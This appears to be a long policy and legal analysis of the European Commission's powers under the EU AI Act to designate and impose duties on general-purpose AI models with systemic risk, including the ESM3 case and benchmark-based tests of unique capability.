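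The Commission still has another power in the same article. Under Article 56(9), it can adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if it finds the code inadequate. These rules would bind every provider, including Meta and others that refused to sign the Code. Neither condition is met for now, because the Code was ready in July 2025 and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted it as adequate soon afterwards. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to keep evaluating codes, and the Commission might one day conclude that commitments written for 2025 models are inadequate for much stronger ones.

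Common rules could make the existing duties stricter in practice, for example by setting a minimum number of evaluations per year, but they could not add new duties. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13, 2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may give further detail but may not supplement or amend the law, even in its non-essential elements. Compulsory outside testing would be a difficult case. The Commission could argue that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes outside testers, so requiring them only adds detail to Article 55. Providers would probably win by arguing that the Commission can't use an implementing act to restore a requirement that Parliament and the Council considered in 2023 and left out.

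Two judgments from September 2025 show how much can depend on which legal instrument the Commission uses. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, based partly on their number of monthly users in the Union. The Commission set out its method for estimating those numbers in the individual implementing decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees. Both companies challenged the decisions.

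The General Court annulled the fee decisions (T-55/24 and T-58/24) because the counting method was an indispensable part of calculating every fee, and the DSA required the Commission to set such a method by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block. The Court did not object to the companies having to pay a fee. It left the decisions in force for up to twelve months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

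These were first-instance judgments on a different law, and they do not bind the Court of Justice. But the Commission could make the same mistake under the AI Act, which requires it to adopt implementing acts on how it conducts model evaluations and imposes fines. If it used one of these acts to require providers to hand over every new model for testing a month before release, it would be creating a general duty in an act meant for procedure. Its position would also be weaker than in the fee cases, where it had the necessary power but used the wrong instrument. The AI Act gives it no power to create this duty by any instrument.

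### Demands on a single provider

The Commission's other powers over models apply to one provider at a time, so it can use them to impose obligations that only one company has, but not to create a new category of rules.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks. The provider must answer, but it does not have to change its model.

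The Commission first used this power in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying the safety questions were mainly about preventing people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required training data summary or had not answered informal enquiries. According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

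Accounts of the number of recipients differ. Euractiv reported on 26 August that more than thirty firms had received copyright questions, with no figure for safety, and a legal commentary on Mondaq repeats this. According to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission said on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than thirty firms in total. In October, Virkkunen gave figures of about ten firms for safety and twenty for copyright, according to TVN24, so the total was probably a little over thirty and the higher copyright figure a misunderstanding. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August, but the first requests must have gone out before 29 August because Euractiv reported them on 26 August.

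The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. Under the Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI *system*, but Article 91, which covers models, has no such option. In practice the Commission may give providers a second chance, since Euractiv reports that it would issue a fine only after repeating an unanswered request.

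A request can put pressure on a company without imposing a duty. For example, a provider that has to explain to its regulator why it gives outside evaluators little access may decide that giving them more is easier.

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can therefore have outsiders test a particular model, but it has to find the experts and run the evaluation itself, because it cannot require every provider to hire them.

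Eliška Andrš notes in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* that national authorities can also ask the Commission to enforce the rules, and that companies that build on a model can file complaints.

The European Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. It can request mitigation only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

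The Commission could give one provider obligations that no other provider has, without a vote by Parliament or the Council. Suppose a new model is the only one that can reliably break into the control software of power stations. The Commission asks the provider about its safeguards, finds the answers incomplete, and has experts test the model. The experts quickly get past the safeguards. The Commission could then request that the provider offer this capability only to vetted security firms and log how they use it.

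Article 93 is less useful for a strategically significant model. If half of Europe's hospitals depended on one model, the main worry might be that the provider would withdraw it or raise the price tenfold. The Commission can order a provider to take a model off the market, but Article 93 does not let it order a provider to keep one available. A duty to keep supplying the hospitals could hardly count as mitigation of systemic risk either, because the Act ties that risk to what a model's high-impact capabilities may do, and here the harm would come from losing the model.

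The Commission's power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The omission may be an oversight, since a recital reprinted by Springlex (2024), an unofficial online edition of the Act, refers to compliance with "the obligations" in general. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55. But if it only wants the provider to protect the model better against theft, it may have to carry out a full evaluation before requesting it.

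Providers can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. This might be the way to secure the most from providers under the present Act. In a competition case, *Commission v Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the Court of Justice accepted that companies may commit to more than the Commission could have imposed. The same reasoning could apply to AI providers, although no court has confirmed this. A provider under investigation might, for example, agree to let outside testers examine its next three models. However, Article 101 does not list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to reopen the case before acting on a breach.

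The usual summary, that a new set of duties needs legislation while measures for a single model may not, is broadly correct. But the Commission has to justify each measure for a single model by the facts of the case, and it has to evaluate the model before asking for mitigation. If it sent the same list of demands to every leading laboratory without looking at their models individually, a court could see the requests as a general rule divided into separate letters, which is roughly what the Commission did with the counting method in the fee cases.

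### What the Omnibus changed

None of the Digital Omnibus's 43 points amending the AI Act changes Articles 51, 52, 53, 55, 91, 92, 93 or 101. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is the new Article 56(6). It also amends Article 97, but only to add two delegated powers concerning high-risk systems to the existing list.

The Omnibus also left the review clause in Article 112 unchanged. It requires the Commission to assess by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and to report on the whole Act a year later. The Commission can propose amendments before then, but nothing requires it to consider a further tier of models.

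The final text gives the AI Office new powers over AI systems, mainly those that a provider builds on its own model. For these systems, the Office can now enter business premises in the Union, seal rooms and records, and order a company to keep documents. It can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and fine companies that break their commitments. For the underlying general-purpose model, the Office still has only the powers in Articles 91 to 93 and the fines in Article 101, although early summaries of the political agreement said that it strengthened the Office's powers over such models.

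If OpenAI obstructs an investigation into ChatGPT, the Office can send inspectors to its premises in the Union and charge it for every day of delay, but if the investigation is into the model that ChatGPT runs on, the Office has to start fining proceedings. The Omnibus allows the Office to use inspection findings for any purpose of the Act, so inspecting a product might also produce evidence about the model. However, the Office would need a genuine reason to inspect the product.

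### Drafting a power to add duties

The Omnibus does contain a power to add obligations by delegated act, but under the EU's Machinery Regulation rather than the AI Act. The Commission must use it to add health and safety requirements for certain high-risk AI systems used in machines. This power is probably lawful, because Parliament and the Council made the political choices before delegating it and left the Commission little to decide. The new requirements must reflect those the AI Act already sets for high-risk systems, and the level of protection must be consistent with that Act.

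The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates very large platforms known as gatekeepers, is a better model for a fast-moving field. Article 12 lets the Commission update gatekeepers' duties by delegated act. It must first find, through a market investigation, that the duties need updating to address practices that are unfair, or that shut out competitors, in the same way as the practices the law already covers. It can then make only the kinds of change the article lists, such as extending a duty to other types of platform service or data, adding conditions to a duty that already has some, or specifying how gatekeepers must comply.

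Even the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law best known for updatable duties, does not let the Commission create entirely new ones on its own. The Commission's 2020 proposal for the DMA would have let it adopt delegated acts when an investigation identified a need for "new obligations", but Parliament and the Council narrowed this power to extending existing duties. Under Article 19 of the final law, if an investigation shows a need for entirely new obligations, the Commission can propose legislation, which Parliament and the Council would have to pass in the normal way.

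For the Commission to have a similar power under the AI Act, Parliament and the Council would therefore have to define the further tier in the law, state its purpose, and set out its main duties. They could then list how the Commission may adjust each duty. For example, if the law required independent testing for models in the tier, the Commission could decide which capabilities the testers must cover. If it required reports of serious incidents, the Commission could extend this to near misses during internal testing. Before each change, the Commission would have to ask the scientific panel for its opinion and then publish evidence that the existing duties did not cover a particular systemic risk.

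The law should also state what the Commission may not add. A licence requirement, a limit on training or a higher maximum fine would each involve the kind of political choice that the Court reserved for legislators in the Frontex case. The Court would probably strike down a clause allowing "any further obligations necessary to address systemic risk", because it would leave nearly all of the content to the Commission.

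A DMA-style power would be slow. The Commission aims to finish a DMA investigation of this kind within 18 months, and Parliament and the Council then have time to object. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, had a rival within weeks. For a capability that only one model has, the Commission would do better to use Article 93 while the danger lasts, and keep delegated acts for duties that several providers will need to follow for years.

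## How does the Commission designate a model today?

A general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. Its provider can notify the Commission that the model has reached the compute threshold, in which case the model enters the class automatically under the Act. Or the Commission can decide that a particular model belongs in the class. Only the second is strictly a designation, and it is the route that matters for a model that stands out for something other than its training compute.

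### Notification by the provider

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. The two-week deadline can start as soon as the provider learns that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. In its FAQ, the Commission says it expects providers to estimate the total before they start a large pre-training run, so the deadline may well pass before training ends.

Providers can choose how to make the estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods. One works from the hardware: how many chips the developer used, for how long and at what speed. The other works from the model's design, and for a typical language model it comes down to a short formula:

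training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split training data into tokens, which are small pieces such as fragments of words. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its provider would have to notify the Commission.

Computation used to generate synthetic data does not count towards a model's total if the data are publicly accessible. According to the FAQ, providers can also leave out the computation used to train the model that generated the data. A small model can therefore learn a good deal from a very large one without the large model's training compute being added to its own.

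Read literally, Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the compute threshold that reached them with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the FAQ, however, the Commission does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model. Small firms therefore don't have to compare their models with the most advanced ones. But if a small model is the first to have a dangerous capability, the Commission will probably have to find out by itself.

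### Contesting the classification

When notifying the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. A provider has a plausible case if its model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and trails the leaders on every major benchmark, but would need an unusual explanation for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

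Contesting the classification does not delay the Article 55 duties. They apply as soon as the model meets the condition, and if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, they end only then. A provider that notifies during training has no final test results to offer, so the Commission may consider information that arrives later, according to its FAQ, and its decision can set conditions for reassessing the model.

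### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

Lawyers disagree about what the provider has to disprove. Article 51(1)(a) puts a model in the class if it has high-impact capabilities and, read literally, sets no other condition. The law firm Freshfields describes the guidelines this way, saying that a provider contests a classification by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. If high-impact capabilities were enough, they argue, the class would include all of the most advanced models, even one that posed no systemic risk because, for example, its guardrails were nearly perfect.

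The wording of Article 52(2) supports the view that high-impact capabilities alone are not enough to establish that a model presents systemic risks. It lets a provider argue that its model presents no such risks "although it meets that requirement", and the requirement is to have high-impact capabilities. The clause would have little purpose if those capabilities were enough.

Their example of perfect guardrails is less convincing. According to the FAQ, safety measures generally do not take a model out of the class, because they only mitigate a risk that the model still presents. The provider would have to show that the model presents no systemic risk even without them. This seems sensible, because Article 55 obliges the provider to mitigate the risk. If good guardrails ended that obligation, the provider could then remove them.

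The burden of proof helps reconcile the two readings. On the notification route, a model enters the class because it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can have it removed by proving that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has no presumption to rely on when it designates a model below the compute threshold. Article 52(4) also refers to designating a model "as presenting systemic risks", so the Commission would be wise to show the risk as well as the capabilities or impact.

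It's harder to say when a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- Only the most advanced models pose this type of risk. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also give some help with a cyberattack.
- The most advanced models have the ability that causes the risk, whether or not other models have it too. This could cover even errors in ordinary text generation.
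- The risk is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.

They would prefer a broader law, but conclude that the third reading fits the present text best. This reading makes it easier to designate a uniquely capable model, since the extra risk is easy to identify when no rival can do the same thing. A widely used model of average ability is harder to designate. An error in such a model might do enormous damage, but if the risk is about the same in ten other models, it is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

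The Commission previously took a broader view. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, says that models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or scaffolding (software around a model that helps it plan and use tools). A provider designated mainly for its number of users could cite Hacker and colleagues' reading of the definition, and the Commission could respond with Article 51(1)(b), which mentions "capabilities or an impact".

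### Designation by decision

The Commission can designate a model that a provider should have notified but didn't. It can also designate one that no provider had to notify, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. *Recital 113*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, describes these alerts as an addition to the AI Office's own monitoring.

The panel has 60 independent experts, and its remit includes classifying models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* adds that members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, with at most three from any one country. Yoshua Bengio is a member.

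Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level (point a) or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (point b). The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. Article 52(4), which covers designation, mentions only alerts under point (a), although point (b) seems intended for designation. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission could respond to an alert under point (b) by designating the model on its own initiative. The Commission does not have to act on either kind of alert.

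Whatever prompts the decision, the Commission assesses the model using the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Capability, indirectly |
| (c) Training compute, or related figures such as cost, time and energy | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) Types of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences | Capability, and the field in which to compare it |
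| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, directly |
| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The Act does not weight the criteria or require a model to score highly on all of them. The first three describe what went into a model, so they are only indirect evidence of what it can do. Criterion (e) is likely to matter most for a model that can act on its own, and the FAQ says autonomy and the use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation.

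None of the seven criteria covers whether a model is the only one with a particular capability or how well its users would cope without it, although criteria (f) and (g) do cover the number of users.

A designation has no expiry date. Six months after the decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment, giving objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account, but it may decide not to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

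If a model was designated for a unique capability, a rival matching that capability would be a poor reason to lift the designation, because a model only has to match the most advanced models to stay in the class. The provider would have a better case once the most advanced models had clearly surpassed its own.

### ESM3, a model for designing proteins

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) tests these rules on ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 is well below the compute threshold and does not write text. A user gives it part of a protein's amino acid sequence, part of its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the company offers the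 other two only through an interface with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues worry that ESM3 could help someone build a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including designing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that experiments have not confirmed them. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

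Qureshi and colleagues rely mainly on two of the seven Annex XIII criteria: the type of input and output (d) and state-of-the-art capability, which falls under (e). The other five give their case little support.

ESM3 is unremarkable on parameters (a) and data (b). The paper reports 771 billion training tokens, whereas leading language models train on many trillions.

On compute (c), the paper reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the threshold, and attributes this figure to the smallest version. That looks like a mistake. The formula in the guidelines gives a much lower result:

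6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The same calculation gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the version with 98 billion parameters, and repeated passes over the data could explain the rest of the reported figure. That figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version. But Qureshi and colleagues base their case on the smallest one, which people can run on their own machines without the company's filters. If the formula is roughly right, that version's training compute is about 1,500 times below the systemic-risk threshold.

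Criterion (d) is their best argument. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a special type of input or output, so legislators evidently had biology in mind. But the annex only requires the Commission to take such inputs and outputs into account, and a model that handles them badly would be unlikely to qualify.

On criterion (e), capability, Qureshi and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work that presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design. ESM3 dates from 2024, so the Commission would have to check whether that is still true. Article 51 requires a comparison with the most advanced *general-purpose* models, so the Commission would also have to explain why leading in protein design is equivalent to having their capabilities. The parts of this criterion that concern autonomy and tools do not strengthen the case for designating ESM3.

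The paper gives no user numbers for criteria (f) and (g). People can download the smallest version without becoming registered users of the company, so these criteria could miss much of its spread.

This case is weak, but the Commission might be able to strengthen it by properly testing how much ESM3 adds to an attacker's capabilities. A more basic difficulty is that Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, and ESM3 may not be one.

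ESM3 generates proteins rather than language, images or video, so it does not meet the guidelines' test for general-purpose models. The smallest version probably also falls below the test's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines' examples of models outside the definition include one trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically for weather patterns or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues consider this example close to ESM3's profile.

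The European Commission allows exceptions in both directions, so a model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues point out that ESM3 can generate new protein sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fold into a given structure and identify a protein's function. They also cite the recital that associates significant generality with a billion parameters and large-scale training, since even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. In earlier answers, the Commission accepted that a model developed for a number of tasks "in a specific domain" can be general-purpose, which slightly supports their case.

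Still, all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, whereas Recital 99's typical example of a general-purpose model is a large generative model that produces content such as text, audio, images or video and can be used for a wide range of tasks. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this does not prove that legislators meant to include specialised biology models, because a language model that also reads DNA would fit the same wording. Under the current guidelines, ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model, as Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude. The Act itself leaves more room to classify it as one, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

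Two further obstacles would remain. The FAQ notes that the Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. EvolutionaryScale could claim this exclusion for the free research version, but would struggle to claim it for versions it offers commercially. Because the company released ESM3 before August 2025, it would probably have until August 2027 to comply with any new duties. By then it could do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

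Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer that the Commission also revise its guidelines, which it can do by itself. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because the first designation of a biology model would then not rest on an exception to the Commission's own test. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. Only this amendment would reliably cover a uniquely capable model with a narrow field, and it would need a vote in Parliament and Council.

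### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list should include models from both routes. The Commission had apparently not published a list by late October 2026. Its page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list. There is also no known official announcement of a designation or a qualified alert.

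For alerts, the explanation may just be timing. Article 90 has applied only since 2 August 2026, and the panel had held its first meeting by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. But the power to designate models and the duty to publish a list have applied since August 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that at least 33 models were above the threshold by mid-2025, although the Commission has not yet published its list of models in this class. Providers of models from that period generally have until August 2027 to comply, but a provider that has since put a new model on the market should already have notified the Commission if the model is above the threshold. Trade secrets might justify withholding a model's exact training compute, but they hardly justify withholding the name of a publicly available model. Until the list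 appears, a bank or hospital that builds on a model has no official place to check whether the model's provider has duties under Article 55, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a provider has notified the Commission.

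## How can a regulator show that a model is uniquely capable?

Annex XIII has no criterion for uniqueness, so a regulator that wanted to impose extra duties on that ground would have to choose its own test. It would then need to show that the model can do something no rival's available model can, which would be awkward to prove because it is a claim about every other model on the market.

### A lead over rivals or a level of danger

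A model qualifies under a relative test if it beats its best rival by a set margin. An absolute test sets a danger level, such as being able to take over a company's network without help, and any model that passes that level qualifies, however many rivals can do the same. The Act's test for high-impact capabilities is also relative, but a model can meet it without being ahead of its rivals.

The choice between a relative and an absolute test would have mattered in the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that models can attack safely. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range with 32 steps. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. A relative test based on this range would have covered Mythos Preview in April but not in May, while an absolute test would have continued to cover it and added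 GPT-5.5. The absolute test gives the more sensible result for a hospital's security team, because the arrival of a second model that can break into a network hardly reduces the danger.

A relative test can also flag harmless models. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. This is one of the largest leads in the field, but moving simulated objects well doesn't threaten public safety.

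Company thresholds show how an absolute test would work over a longer period. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it defines in its own safety policy. Both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, reached the same level, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If a regulator adopted that level as its threshold, all three models would qualify.

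These releases also show why a relative test should compare a model only with other companies' models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol came within half a point of the new Astra on a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. If Sol counted as a rival to Astra, a company could avoid designation by releasing a slightly weaker model of its own on the same day.

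To show that a model is uniquely capable, a regulator would need to establish first that it has passed a danger level, and then that no other company's available model has done so. Mythos Preview would have met both conditions for about a month, so uniqueness is a better reason to examine a model quickly than to regulate it for years.

### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest evidence to get early, since providers can estimate it before training starts. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, had outside experts study it, among other subjects, between September 2024 and June 2025. According to the European Commission, the six reports, published in October 2025, also cover how to decide whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, and how to identify high-impact capabilities. The reports informed the Commission's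 guidelines but do not necessarily represent its opinion.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) treats cumulative compute as a proxy for capability. It discusses why compute is difficult to estimate for models with complex architectures and why standard methods are needed. It also considers how an authority could verify the training runs that companies declare and detect those they don't. A company with an undeclared run could have the strongest model in the world without appearing in any compute ranking.

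Even perfect compute figures would not show which model is best. Grok-3 had the highest estimated training compute on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It scores 139.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out a week later and probably used far less training compute, scores 146.4. A regulator that used compute to identify a uniquely capable model in April 2025 would have picked the wrong company. The AI Office can use compute to decide which training runs to watch, but compute doesn't show what a finished model can do.

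### Combined benchmark indices

A benchmark index measures capability more directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests building one from existing benchmarks by principal components analysis and using it to identify models with high-impact capabilities. If fifty models take ten tests, the models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, so a single weighted score can capture most of the differences between them. The analysis calculates the weights from the test results.

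The proposal is meant for the class as a whole. To identify a single leader, a regulator would also have to set a margin. The Epoch index goes back far enough to test a margin of, say, three points over the best model from another company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and it scored 165 on the index. Its best rival was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.7:

165 − 161.7 = 3.3 points

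Fable 5.1 would therefore have qualified. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. That was only two points ahead of Fable 5.1, so no model would have qualified any longer. The Commission could hardly have notified Anthropic of the designation in those two days.

Even on 1 September, a small change to the rule would have produced a different result. If the comparison had included models from the same company, Fable 5.1's lead would have been only 2.5 points, because Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5 had 162.5. Fable 5.1's score of 165 is also rounded. If the exact score was 164.6, its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was 2.9 points and it never qualified.

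Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's scores since 2023 gives six earlier cases:

| Model | Lead on release | Period with a lead of at least three points | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.5 | 14 March 2023 – 29 February 2024 | 352 |
| o1-mini | 6.6 | 12 September – 22 October 2024 | 40 |
| o1 | 7.5 | 17 December 2024 – 20 January 2025 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 7 August – 18 November 2025 | 103 |
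| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.6 | 5 March – 16 April 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23 April – 9 June 2026 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 3 | 1 – 3 September 2026 | 2 |

Of the seven models, only GPT-4 would still have passed the test six months after its designation, when a provider can first ask the Commission to reassess. The other six would have stayed designated for at least eleven weeks after they stopped qualifying, and Fable 5.1 for almost six months.

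Some of these results depend on differences too small for an engineer to call one lead unique and another ordinary. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 would have ended o1's designation by cutting o1's lead to 2.95 points, while GPT-5 would have qualified for more than three months even though its lead fell as low as 3.07.

The table also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, the model that worried governments most, because Epoch AI's data contain no score for it. In April 2026 the test would have singled out GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro instead. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index and gave Mythos Preview 159.2, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. However, the two versions use different scales, so a regulator could not insert that number directly into Epoch's ranking.

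#### How large a lead would be convincing?

Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval with most scores, which gives an idea of the measurement error. The interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and the one for GPT-5.5 Pro from 159.0 to 164.9, or about 3.2 and 3.0 points on either side of the score. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the gap between the models is:

√(3.2² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.4 points

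A lead of three points is therefore within the margin of error. The models take many of the same tests, so their errors are probably related and the true margin may be somewhat different. Requiring a lead of 4.4 points would remove Fable 5.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro from the table, leaving four models in three and a half years. This test would be more reliable but slower. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 4.4 points is nearly four months of progress by the whole industry.

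The index also changes. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new benchmarks that feed into it. Early reports that month put Claude Opus 5 at 159, while Epoch's later table has it at 161.6. That rise of 2.6 points is most of a three-point margin, yet the model had not changed. A regulator could avoid this by fixing the list of benchmarks for a year, but models improve so fast that some of the tests would soon be too easy to distinguish the leading models.

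#### Seven weeks at the top

Even a narrow lead now lasts only briefly. GPT-4 was first on the index for about a year, and Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, by o1, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would probably change three or four times between a designation and the provider's first chance to ask for a reassessment.

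The lead is a little longer if the regulator compares a model only with those that anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. This gap matters because a company can restrict access to a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Four months would give a regulator time to act, for example by making sure that software firms patch the flaws a new model can find, but it is still shorter than the reassessment interval.

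#### What an average hides

An index is also a poor way to find a model that excels in just one field. Suppose an index is the plain average of twenty tests, only one of which covers cyber. A model that is 40 percentage points ahead of its rivals on the cyber test and level with them on the other nineteen would lead by two points overall. If further review required a three-point lead, the model would not qualify.

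Fable 5 is a real example, although a harmless one. It scored 88% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points on Epoch's index, but it led the ordinary GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points, enough to pass the test. A rule would therefore also have to specify which version of a rival counts.

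Indices can also differ on which model is ahead. Improvado, a software company that compared Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra, found them tied at 53 on the index of the research firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored higher on Epoch's index, while Fable 5.1 led a ranking of AI agents by the evaluation site LMArena, though within the margin of error. A provider that objected to its designation could therefore easily find a ranking in which its model did not come first.

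By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both, and four other models, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high rank on an index is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached any particular level of practical ability, which matters more for safety than rank does.

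### Task time horizons

A time horizon comes closer to an absolute measure. METR, a non-profit research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. A time horizon is easier for a lawmaker to interpret than 165 points on an index. It also bears directly on autonomy, which matters if regulators fear that a model could carry out a long attack without supervision.

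The method worked well while models failed at most long tasks. For an early version of Mythos Preview, however, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The curve can show the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks as well as completing others. If a set has only a few tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success can shift the estimate by many hours. METR also said the estimates it published in June 2026 were not robust.

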